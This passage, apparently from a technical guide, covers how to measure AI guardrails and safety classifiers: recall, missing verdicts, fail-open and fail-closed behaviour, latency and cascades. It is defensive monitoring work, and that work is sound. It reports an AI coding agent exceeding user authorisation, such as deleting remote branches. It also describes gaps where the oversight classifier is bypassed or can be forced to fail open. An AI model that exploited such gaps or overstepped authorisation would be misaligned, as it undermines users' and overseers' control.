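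Flagged requests already have labels, but measuring the judge only on them reintroduces verification bias, because violations that the detector caught are probably easier for the judge too. Suppose the judge catches 95% of those but only half of the ones the detector missed. It finds 90 of the 180, the team divides by 0.95 and concludes that there were 95 misses, and recall comes out at 88%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the calibration data and the test data differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that this holds only if the judge's error rates are the same on both. They differed in Fiedler's tests on biology questions, where one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, on a scale from 0 (verdicts carry no information) to 1 (verdicts are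 perfect). In one such comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

### Running two detectors

A gateway can estimate a detector's recall by running two detectors, one of them in shadow mode, and counting how many of the second detector's confirmed violations the first also flagged. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If reviewers confirm 450 violations among the second detector's flags, and the first detector flagged 360 of them, the first detector's estimated recall is 360 / 450, or 80%. Reviewers don't have to read any requests that neither detector flagged.

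This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the detectors work independently and that every violation is equally easy to catch. Rafe and Das list these as the assumptions that fail most often. In practice, some violations are harder to catch than others. Suppose 600 of the chat's 900 violations are blatant and 300 are disguised. The first detector catches all the blatant ones and 120 disguised ones, and the second catches 400 and 50. Even if the two are independent within each group, they will have about 420 violations in common, and the first detector's estimated recall will be 93% when its true recall is 80%. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, reject the method for a related problem, estimating wrongful removals from audits and appeals, and call the result "unstable to the point of uselessness". That seems too harsh for two detectors, because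 the direction of the error is usually known. If the same violations are easy for both to catch, the estimate is too high, so a low estimate still means that recall is low. The exception is a second detector trained on the first one's misses, which would make the estimate too low.

Comparing the recall of two detectors is easier than measuring the recall of either one. Petegrosso and colleagues gave their old and new models to randomly chosen groups of users at the same time, then ran each model on what the other had accepted. If the new detector flags 90% of the violations the old one caught, and the old one flags 80% of those the new one caught, the new detector's recall is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125 times as high. This method doesn't assume the two detectors are independent, and it works for a gateway that keeps only the text of flagged requests. But the ratio is the same whether recall rose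 from 80% to 90% or from 40% to 45%.

### What existing records can rule out

Some misses reach the operator anyway, through complaints or investigations. They are a poor basis for an estimate, since nobody knows what share of misses gets reported. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show that they still set a ceiling on recall. If a platform made T correct removals, and later removed C more items after users reported them, it missed at least C violations, so:

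recall ≤ T / (T + C)

If users report few of the misses, C is small and the ceiling on recall is high, but still valid. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million items and confirms 140,000 misses. Its recall is at most 87.7%, even if every removal was correct, so it cannot reach a target of 95%. The paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't test the method on real records.

For the ceiling to hold, T has to be an upper limit. If a platform makes 100 removals, all correct, and confirms 5 misses, its recall can be as high as 95.24%, but an audit that happens to estimate precision at 95% would set T at 95 and give a "ceiling" of 95%. T also has to include violations removed by every other route, or the ceiling will be too low. The platform must also leave out reports that it granted out of goodwill or because the policy had changed. Since the platform decides which reports to confirm,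 it can raise its ceiling by confirming fewer.

The ceiling is less useful for a chat gateway than for social media. Other people see a post and can report it, but a customer who gets instructions for cloning a card is unlikely to complain. Suppose the shop's fraud team traces 40 misses back to the support chat. With the 720 confirmed violations as T, recall is at most 95%. If the team has not labelled its flags and uses all 5,216 as T, the ceiling is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. The bound works best for a precise detector whose misses do visible damage.

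### Recall on test attacks

Most published recall figures come from collections of known violations, which take much less work to build than a search of live traffic. Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, shows what an operator can and cannot learn from such collections. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow risky commands that users could otherwise choose to approve themselves. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports results on three data sets.

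| Data set | Number of actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% of harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The 10,000 real actions show how often the classifier interrupts ordinary work at Anthropic. They can't be used to measure recall, because Anthropic does not report how many of the allowed actions were dangerous. Finding that out would take the kind of sampling described above.

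The 52 overeager actions are the closest thing to a measure of recall in real use. In each, Claude exceeded what the user had authorised, for example by deleting remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches". Nine misses in 52 is 17%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also has verification bias. Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it lacks the dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well be worse at catching those. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier reads, so the miss rate on new cases is probably somewhat higher.

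The synthetic attempts give a tighter interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for how often the classifier misses attacks like the ones Anthropic generated. They can't reveal the most common failure among the overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not approved overwriting the project's history.

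Like the second check proposed earlier for the support chat, the second stage removes false positives but loses some recall. None of the figures cover actions that the classifier never sees, such as edits to files inside the project.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer miss rate, from a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic's own study comparing the classifier with human reviewers used another set of dangerous commands and found a miss rate of 11%. These rates can't be ranked or averaged, because each depends on which examples were chosen for the test.

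The support chat shows how much recall can depend on the mix of violations. Its detector catches every blatant violation and 40% of the disguised ones, so its recall on live traffic, where two-thirds of violations are blatant, is 80%. It would score 70% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, and perhaps 40% on a set written by security testers, who have no reason to be blatant. The 80% measures how much of last week's harm the guardrail stopped. The 40% is a better guide to what a determined attacker will get through, even if none appeared last week. A team could calculate recall on live traffic from the test results if it knew the mix of violations in that traffic, but it knows the mix only among the violations it caught.

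Operators need test cases for their own rules. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested safety classifiers on a rule their training had not covered, like one a company might add for its own product. Recall on the new rule came within 1.8 percentage points of recall on the familiar ones only after a further check on the classifiers' verdicts. Across the tests, that check caught up to 81% of the unsafe items a classifier had passed. A shop that forbids its assistant to promise refunds will therefore learn little from a vendor's recall on violent crime, and has to write its own test prompts that try to get the assistant to promise one.

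## Requests without a verdict, and slow detectors

The arithmetic so far assumes that every request gets a verdict, but on a real gateway some don't. A verdict is missing when no detector gave a valid judgement on the request. Such a request belongs in none of the four cells, yet the gateway still has to allow or deny it. If several checks run on a request, a single flag is enough for a verdict, but "not flagged" requires every check to finish.

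From here on, 2% of requests to the invented support chat, or 18,000 a week, have no verdict. This share is plausible. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail rejects requests longer than 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) before its classifier runs, and that 2.1% of 23,738 sampled requests were over that limit.

### How verdicts go missing

Sometimes the detector doesn't return a verdict in time. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential data and times out after 10 seconds by default. Network failures and replies that the filter can't parse also leave the request without a verdict.

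Unparseable replies can be very common when the detector is a language model. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that review whether an agent has permission for an action such as a refund. When they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give a decision along with the policy requirements and evidence behind it, between 117 and 124 of its 160 replies contained no usable decision. The replies had ended normally, so the fault was in the format. Forcing the output into a fixed structure produced a usable decision in every reply, though some of those decisions were wrong.

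Other requests contain material that the detector can't read or never receives. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the documentation for the AISIX gateway, warns that no guardrail applies to file upload and download routes. The usage log leaves the guardrail fields empty for these requests and doesn't flag them as unchecked. Cloudflare's guardrails read the web address of a generated image but don't look at the image, and they skip the answers of model types they don't recognise. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* also lists only eight supported languages. A detector will often label text in an unsupported language anyway, and nothing in the log shows that the label is unreliable (a later section measures each language separately).

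A detector can also judge only part of a request. AISIX has a setting that limits the input check to the latest turn of a conversation, so that one old message doesn't block every later request. This is sensible for a chat, but the verdict then doesn't cover the earlier turns, which the model still receives.

Streamed answers reach the user piece by piece as the model writes them. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the guardrail evaluates a streamed answer and logs the result, but the user receives the whole answer whatever the result. The detector gave a verdict, so the request counts towards its recall, but it shouldn't count as a violation that the guardrail stopped.

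Finally, some gaps are deliberate. Claude Code's auto mode, whose error rates appeared in the previous section, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without a check. So do commands that the user has chosen always to allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them in version control.
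3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web fetches and changes outside the project.

Anthropic says that most actions never reach the third tier, which keeps routine coding fast. The risk is smaller than that share suggests, because if the agent writes a script into the project and then runs it, the classifier examines the script's contents first. Auto mode also suspends user rules that allow arbitrary shell commands, since those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete.

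An operator should log exempt actions under a separate reason and exclude them from the missing-verdict rate, because nothing failed. It should also report the share of all actions the detector covers, since a classifier with high recall on a tenth of the traffic may protect very little.

### Counting missing verdicts

A missing verdict is different from an uncertain score. If a detector scores a request at 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, it narrowly classifies the request as harmless. That request belongs in the table, and a low enough threshold would flag it. Changing the threshold can't produce a verdict for a request that has no score.

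Some detectors can answer "unknown". Jing and colleagues count this as an abstention, separately from replies they could not parse. For an operator both are missing verdicts, but they need different reason codes, because a clearer policy might fix an abstention but not a broken format. An empty message, by contrast, is easy to judge. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which defines checks for automated agents, similarly lets a check report that it cannot judge only in a few listed cases, and finding nothing to check isn't one of them.

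Once the log records why each verdict is missing, the team has to decide how to count these requests in its error rates. On the support chat, the detector wrongly flags about 4,406 of the harmless requests it judges, which is still 0.5%. If the team counts the 18,000 requests without a verdict as not flagged, the false positive rate falls to 0.49%. If it counts them as flagged because the gateway denied them, the rate rises to 2.49%.

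Counting requests without a verdict as "not flagged" is the worst choice, because it makes a detector look better when it fails more often. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software-release gate that made this mistake for two weeks. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, and passed the release if there were none. One part of the gate had run neither of its two checks, so it found no violations and passed.

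*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proposes a separate "unevaluated" state for actions without a verdict and leaves them out of the denominator. Jing and colleagues keep every case in every denominator. Both methods are useful, because the first shows how good the detector is when it works and the second shows what happens to users, who don't care whether a detector or a timeout blocked them. A team should publish both rates and the gap between them. Uber, for example, reports a false-block rate below 1% in production. If the 2.1% of requests that are too long end as denials, and most of them are harmless, that rate can't include them.

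AISIX logs a request as "blocked" both when a detector flags it and when the check fails and the gateway refuses the request. A separate field, error_type, distinguishes the two cases, and API7 tells operators to filter on it. In its version of shadow mode, AISIX logs a check that couldn't finish as "would_block" and includes the cause. A team that counts every "would_block" as a flag will therefore overestimate how often its new guardrail flags requests.

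### Failing open and failing closed

When a check fails to return a verdict, a guardrail that fails closed denies the request, and one that fails open lets it through. This behavior is often a default setting that is easy to miss. Cloudflare blocks the request if the operator has set any harm category to block, and lets it through unchecked if the categories are only set to flag. AISIX failed open by default until version 0.11.0, which changed the default to fail closed. An operator who upgrades without setting the option can therefore see denials jump even though the detector and the traffic haven't changed.

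Suppose first that verdicts on the support chat go missing at random. The requests without a verdict then include 18 violations and 17,982 harmless requests. If the gateway fails closed, it denies all 17,982 harmless requests, about four times the 4,406 that the detector wrongly flags. Only 3.1% of all denials are then correct, although the precision of the flags is still 13.8%. If the gateway fails open, the detector catches 80% of the 882 violations it sees, or about 706, and recall over all 900 is 78.4%.

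The result changes if violations are more likely to go without a verdict. If 30% of them, or 270, have no verdict, the detector returns verdicts on the other 630 and catches 504.

| Violations in the gap | Recall if failing open | Violations denied if failing closed | Harmless requests denied because no verdict came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (missing at random) | 78.4% | 80.4% | 17,982 |
| 270 (30% of violations) | 56.0% | 86.0% | 17,730 |

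If verdicts go missing at random on the support chat, failing closed wrongly denies 999 requests for each violation it stops. That is hard to defend when the detector itself wrongly denies about six. If the requests without a verdict include 270 violations, the ratio falls to 66. On the coding assistant, where 2% of requests are violating, the ratio is 49 even if verdicts go missing at random, and the user is a colleague who can ask for help. The choice between failing open and failing closed should therefore be made separately for each route.

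*PolicyGuard* gives a good argument for failing closed: a leak of confidential data can't be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Failing open also lets anyone who can make the check fail, for example by sending an enormous or malformed input, get past the guardrail, whereas failing closed only blocks the attacker. However, Jing and colleagues point out that repeated wrongful denials may lead users to turn the guardrail off.

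Failing closed can also make a broken detector look excellent. In one run by Jing and colleagues, the reviewer with the formatting problem blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the reply was unusable. It also let only 10 of 80 permitted actions through. With the fixed output structure, it still blocked all 80 forbidden actions and let 71 of the permitted ones through. A team that counted only blocked forbidden actions would see no difference between the two setups.

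### What a team can say about the gap

The scenarios above assume a known number of violations in the gap, but teams usually don't know it. From the sampling described in the previous section, a team may know that the detector caught about 706 of the 882 violations among requests with verdicts. If none of the 18,000 requests without verdicts are violations, recall is 80%. If all of them are, recall is 706 out of 18,882, or 3.7%. The lower figure is implausible, but nothing in the log rules it out. A team that reports 78.4% has assumed that violations are as common in the gap as in the rest of the traffic.

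A fairly small labelled sample of the gap removes most of this uncertainty. If reviewers label 1,000 of the 18,000 requests at random and find no violations, the rule of three puts the violating share of the gap at no more than about 0.3%, or 54 requests, so recall is at least 75%. Labelling 1,000 of all allowed requests could not rule out a recall as low as 21%, because that group is 50 times larger. If the gap contains 270 violations, the sample will include about 15, and the team can estimate recall at roughly 47% to 65%, a wide range but enough to show that something is wrong.

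The team should sample each cause separately, since requests that timed out may be very different from requests that the detector refused to judge. For timeouts, it can also rerun the detector overnight and fill in the missing verdicts. Rerunning doesn't help with languages or files that the detector can't handle, so people have to read those requests. All of this works only if the gateway kept the text.

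### Verdicts that go missing for a reason

There is good evidence that models can fail to give a verdict much more often on harmful material. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether language models could screen biological sequences for hazards, using 100 benign sequences and 100 harmless stand-ins for toxins, which the models were supposed to catch. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on 82 of the benign sequences but only 29 of the stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a verdict on 63 of the benign sequences and 43 of the stand-ins. Overall, Opus declined to judge 44.5% of the sequences and Sonnet declined to judge 47%.

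These models' recall depends almost entirely on how declined sequences are counted. Opus flagged 11 of the 29 toxin stand-ins it judged.

| Treatment of declined sequences | Opus: toxin stand-ins flagged | Sonnet: toxin stand-ins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 38% | 5% |
| Counted as allowed (fail open) | 11% | 2% |
| Counted as flagged (fail closed) | 82% | 59% |

Under the last rule, Opus would also flag 18% of the benign sequences and Sonnet 37%. The 38% and 5% cover only the sequences on which each model gave a verdict, and Ali and colleagues warn against reading them as screening performance.

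In the same test, DeepSeek-v4-flash returned no response for 65 of the 200 sequences, but these gaps were less harmful because they fell almost equally on both classes, about 31 toxin stand-ins and 34 benign sequences. Its recall of 78% on the sequences it judged is therefore probably a fair estimate of how well it recognises the toxin stand-ins, although an operator who failed open would catch only 54% of them.

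Ali and colleagues record refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, which makes this comparison possible. A plausible cause of the refusals is the provider's usage-policy filter, which blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier run. A general-purpose model used as a detector has its own guardrails, and these may stop it from examining the material an operator most wants examined. The test used 200 chosen sequences, so its percentages can't be assumed to hold for a support chat, but an operator who uses such a model for screening should check its refusals first.

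Length can have the same effect without any refusal, because attackers sometimes hide an instruction in a long document, and long text is more likely to exceed a length limit or time out. Traffic peaks matter too, if the people misusing a service are active at the same time as everyone else.

### How long a check takes

Users wait for a blocking check, so its latency matters even when it returns a verdict. Half of the checks finish within the median latency (P50), 95% within P95, and 99% within P99. On the support chat, checks on 9,000 requests a week take longer than P99.

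Median latency can be low even when some requests take much longer. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports on a detector that settles about 90% of requests in one step and sends the rest for further analysis. Its median latency is 53 milliseconds and its 90th percentile is 60, but its 95th is 571. Almost no request takes close to the mean of 104 milliseconds. These figures combine separate measurements of each step on servers that were already running, so they leave out queues and cold starts, which would make the slowest requests slower.

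A detector's latency depends on load as well as on the model. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, measured a small guard model on one 80 GB NVIDIA A100 GPU. A single request took about 20 milliseconds. At 194 requests a second, median latency rose to 480 milliseconds and P99 to 900. A comparison model, GLiNER2, did much worse under load. In one software setup, 12.95% of its requests failed or timed out, though none did in two other setups. Testing one request at a time would not have revealed the slowdown or the failures.

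Small tests also give unreliable estimates of tail latency. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) measured a lightweight classifier on 100 prompts, so its P99 latency depends on one or two of them.

| Detector | Hardware and load | Median | P90 | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | one accelerator, 5 requests a second | 19 ms | 57 ms | | 77 ms |
| Pal and colleagues | one accelerator, 50 requests a second | 25 ms | 61 ms | | 104 ms |
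| *Reflex-Guard*, logistic regression | Tesla T4, one request at a time | 41 ms | | | 326 ms |
| Goehausen and Sousa | the company's production hardware | 53 ms | 60 ms | 571 ms | 612 ms |
| Minko and colleagues, small guard | A100 80 GB, 194 requests a second | 480 ms | | 750 ms | 900 ms |
| Minko and colleagues, GLiNER2 with 12.95% errors | A100 80 GB, 84 requests a second | 1,200 ms | | 2,000 ms | 2,400 ms |

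The rows can't be used to rank the detectors because hardware, load and text length differ. Uber's figures also exclude time spent on the network and in the rest of the application. Its classifier is a fairly large language model, but it is fast because it outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", and because about 93% of its input is the same policy preamble every time, which the system processes once and reuses. Models accessed through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't reliably meet Uber's 100-millisecond limit. Cloudflare, which runs a general safety model for its customers, says its guardrails typically add about 500 milliseconds to a request.

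The delay a user experiences depends on whether the checks run in series or in parallel. In series, their times add up, so five checks like the one in *Reflex-Guard*, which took 53 milliseconds on average, would add 266 milliseconds. In parallel, the user waits only for the slowest of the five. Each check has a 1% chance of exceeding its own P99, so if the delays are independent, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%. The P95 of the whole set is then about as slow as the P99 of a single check. An operator who adds checks in parallel may therefore see no change in the median but a clear increase at the 95th percentile.

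An input check can also run while the model starts on its answer. The check then delays the user only if it is still running when the first word is ready. If it blocks the request, the computation used on the answer is wasted.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

The delay from output checks is harder to hide, because many chat products stream the answer. The simplest method is to hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, as Cloudflare does on its other interface. The check itself may be quick, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports generation times of 9.8 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 99.2 for a 70-billion-parameter one. At those speeds, the user would wait about 1.6 or 16 seconds for a 160-token answer.

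*SentGuard* (2026) compares three ways to check answers of about that length, using a guard model that takes 36 milliseconds per call. A single check at the end adds 36 milliseconds, but by then the user may have read the whole answer. Stopping the model after each piece of about ten tokens to check it takes 16 calls and adds 576 milliseconds. Checking each piece while the model writes the next adds little more than the final check, as long as the guard keeps up. Even at 320 tokens a second, where the model writes slightly faster than the guard checks, the delay was 102.5 milliseconds.

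A guard keeps up if it decides before the model produces the next piece of text. *Predict, Don't React* calculates the ratio of the guard's decision time to the model's generation time for single tokens. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. The 36-millisecond guard could check every token of the larger Llama model but not of the smaller one, which writes a token in 9.8 milliseconds. It could keep up with both if it checked ten tokens at a time. Checking larger pieces therefore allows a slower guard, but the user may see more of a harmful answer before the guardrail stops it.

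A lighter method can check every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token to an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A800, or about 1.2 seconds spread over a 512-token answer.

Buffering streamed answers can also leave some without a verdict. AISIX buffers each answer until the guardrail has checked it, up to a default limit of 262,144 bytes. It blocks longer answers unless the operator has chosen to release them unchecked. The log doesn't record these unchecked answers as bypassing the guardrail, so an operator who uses this option needs to count them some other way.

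### Cascades, and where to set the timeout

A cascade reduces the cost of checking by running a cheap check on all traffic and a better, more expensive one only on what the first one flags. The first check can raise many false alarms, because each only leads to a second check. But it needs to miss few violations, because those it misses never reach the second check, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first check's.

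Cunningham and colleagues built two versions of a cascade for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. In one, a small language model read every exchange and passed about 10% to a model that used roughly three times as much compute. This setup used 5.4 times less compute than a single classifier reading everything, but a threefold reduction came from switching to a newer classifier, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8. The small model accounted for about 77% of the compute because it read all the traffic.

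The production version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, and the whole system uses about 40 times less than the single classifier. Most users wait less, but those whose requests go to the second check wait longer. This delay is visible at P95 if 10% of requests go to the second check, as in Goehausen and Sousa's figures, but only at P99 if 4% do.

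The timeout determines how many slow checks end without a verdict. If a gateway stops waiting at the 98th percentile of latency, 2% of its checks won't finish, which is 18,000 requests in the support chat example. Raising the timeout to the 99th percentile halves the number of missing verdicts but makes some users wait longer. A slightly longer wait can recover many verdicts. In Goehausen and Sousa's system, a timeout of 500 milliseconds would cut off more than 5% of requests, but the slowest request they observed took 699 milliseconds, so waiting another 200 milliseconds would have produced a verdict on all of them.

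Timeouts in a cascade are also likely to affect violations disproportionately. Suppose the support chat uses a cascade with the same overall recall of 80%. The first check sends 90,000 requests a week to the second, which times out on a fifth of them. That again leaves 18,000 requests, or 2% of traffic, without a verdict. But every violation the cascade catches has to pass through the second check, so if the gateway fails open, it loses a fifth of those catches and recall falls to 64%. When the same number of verdicts went missing at random, recall fell only to 78.4%. The missing-verdict rate is 2% in both cases, so the gateway should log timeouts separately for each stage.

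## Measuring each route separately

Both routes of the hypothetical gateway have a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and they differ only in prevalence. Real routes also differ in how people word harmless requests, how many checks run on each request, how much of the request those checks cover, and how much harm a mistake does. An operator therefore can't apply a detector's error rates or threshold from one route to another.

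### The same detector on different text

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms, which it does not name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, finished the tests before March 10, 2025. It sent every platform the same 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its rules), kept the underlying model the same, and set every filter to its strictest level. These are the prompts that the input filters blocked:

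| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: code review | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Harmless: maths | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Harmless: general knowledge | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Harmless: image requests | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All harmless (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |

All seven wrongful blocks on the first two platforms were of code reviews, but seven is too few to say much. Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 and blocked 125 more harmless prompts, most of them maths. Its overall false positive rate of 13.1% depends on Unit 42's mix of prompts. Unit 42 does not report how many prompts each category had, so we can't calculate a rate for each. If each had 250, Platform 3 would have blocked 38% of the maths prompts and about 2% of the general-knowledge ones, and an operator using it for both a homework helper and a travel assistant would have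 seen very different false positive rates on the two.

A few words in a prompt can greatly change a guardrail's false positive rate. *NotInject* is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard model flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while the paper's own model flagged none. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) put a language model in front of six web applications to stop users from reaching other people's data. The model wrongly blocked 7.9% of harmless requests to one application, 6.5% of those to another and none of those to the other four.

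Thresholds don't transfer well either. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that each detector would flag 5% of a curated set of 200 harmless prompts. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which model it guarded. The main problem was the kind of text rather than the small sample, since 200 real users' prompts gave a better threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails based on text similarity. A threshold that raised no alerts on 192 calibration replies flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's after the researchers changed the request templates and source formats. Routes usually differ in both the kind of text they handle and their templates, so a threshold set on one may not suit another.

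Recall varies at least as much. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails on violations they had generated from the written policies of eight fields. LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o, caught 90.2% of the cybersecurity violations and 33.1% of the code generation violations. Results on generated examples can't predict recall on a live route, but a gap that wide would probably persist to some degree. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations and 54% of the instructions that attackers had planted in an agent's tasks. Its false positive rates on the two were 9% and 10%, so a team that tracked only wrongful blocks would have missed the difference in recall.

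### How many checks run, and what they read

Routes tend to accumulate checks, any of which can deny a request. A support chat might have one each for toxic language, card numbers, prompt injection, forbidden topics and promises of refunds. If each has a false positive rate of 0.5% and their mistakes are independent, together they deny 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%, of harmless requests. On the support chat, that is 22,254 a week, compared with 4,496 for a single check. Even if the five checks caught every violation, precision would be 3.9%.

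The benefit of adding a second check depends on whether the two checks miss the same violations. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if their misses were independent. A set of text-matching rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. A second check of a different kind therefore seems to justify its extra false positives better than a second judge does, provided it suits the route. The rule set alone missed 52.9% of actions from a field its rules did not cover.

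Two routes can also run the same guardrail on different amounts of text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a "Comprehensive" setting, which checks everything, and a "Selective" one, which checks only what the calling application has tagged. An application that tags too little will have few flags and no missing verdicts, so its route will appear to have few problems. As with exempt actions, the share of text that the guardrail checked should be reported beside each route's error rates.

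### When traffic moves between routes

The gateway's overall figures can change even when the rates on each route stay the same. In the earlier precision calculation, for a week when every request gets a verdict, doubling the coding assistant's traffic raises the gateway's precision from 31.8% to 41.7%. That route then produces 3,200 correct flags and 980 mistaken ones, which brings the gateway to 3,920 correct flags out of 9,396. The block rate also rises, from 0.73% to 0.85%, which a manager could mistake for a rise in attacks.

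Overall precision can even move in the opposite direction from precision on every route. Suppose a sale doubles the chat's traffic in the same week that a better detector cuts the false positive rate to 0.42% on the chat and 0.4% on the coding assistant. Precision rises on both routes, but overall precision falls because the chat, which has lower precision, now supplies most of the flags.

| Precision | Ordinary week | Coding assistant doubles | Chat doubles, both routes improve |
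|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | 13.8% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Coding assistant | 76.6% | 76.6% | 80.3% |
| Overall, actual traffic | 31.8% | 41.7% | 27.7% |
| Overall, fixed weights | 31.8% | 31.8% | 34.4% |

The last row shows one remedy. Every week, the team weights each route's precision by that route's share of flags in the ordinary week (71.4% for the chat and 28.6% for the coding assistant). Overall precision then changes only when a route's own precision does. For recall, the correct weights are each route's share of violations, and for the false positive rate, each route's share of harmless requests.

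Fixed weights go out of date, and a new route has none until the team recalculates the earlier weeks with it included. They also can't correct for a change in prevalence within a route, which changes precision there even if the detector stays the same. With two routes, it's simpler to publish a figure for each and no overall figure. Actual totals are still the right way to count how many people the gateway blocked.

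### Three hundred slices

Suppose the gateway grows to 20 routes and 15 languages, or 300 slices. Spread evenly, the week's 2,900 violations and 7,306 flags would give each slice about 10 violations and 24 flags. Real traffic is uneven, so many slices would have none. If a slice has 10 known violations and the detector caught 8, its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 94%.

A minimum count of labelled items keeps such numbers out of comparisons. About 100 items keep the interval within 10 percentage points either way. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) notes that with 50, a rate of 10% is still uncertain by about 8 points. The minimum applies to flags for precision, harmless requests for the false positive rate and known violations for recall, so a slice may meet it for only some measures. Labelling 100 flags for each of 300 slices would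 take 30,000 labels, about four times the week's flags. For slices below the minimum, the team should print the raw counts and "too few to measure", because readers may mistake an empty cell for good news. To reach the minimum, it can combine several weeks or merge similar routes.

Every reported rate needs its confidence interval beside it. The usual textbook formula fails for small slices, giving an interval of zero width for 0 mistakes in 27 requests. The Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0% and 100%, runs from 0% to 12%. Ndebugre gives Wilson intervals and explains what they leave out. For the application with the 7.9% false positive rate, the interval is 6% to 10%, based on 810 decisions. Those decisions came from 27 harmless requests repeated 30 times each, so the interval shows how consistently the model judged those requests, not how it would treat new ones. Two mistakes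 in 27 different requests would give an interval of 2% to 23%. Live traffic has the same problem when a script sends one message hundreds of times, so the team should count distinct requests.

Partial pooling makes better use of small slices. It moves each slice's estimate toward the average of similar slices, and moves it further when the slice has fewer labels. The weight on the slice's own figure is:

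w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates between slices, and d is the sampling variance of this slice's estimate. Suppose precision on a group of similar routes averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points between routes. A small route has 16 labelled flags, and 2 are correct, so its measured precision is 12.5%. Its sampling variance is about 0.25 / 16, the same as σ², so w is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 31%. The standard error falls from 12.5 points to 8.8. If the route had 160 labelled flags and the same measured precision, w would be 0.91 and the pooled estimate 16%.

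Several studies, including *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), found that estimates of this kind have lower error than estimates made from each group alone. But Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, found that moving estimates toward a common average barely improved them on a benchmark with 34 task types. Most of the gain came from extra information about each slice, such as how earlier models had done on the same questions. The researchers also studied users' ratings of chatbot answers, on a scale of 1 to 100, in 63 slices. In the quarter of slices with the least precise estimates, the average interval was 15 points wide using each slice's labels alone. Adding pooling, a model's predicted ratings and facts about each conversation narrowed it to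 7 points. These methods require a random sample. When the researchers sampled rejected answers at about twice the rate of others, the estimates stayed biased however many labels they added.

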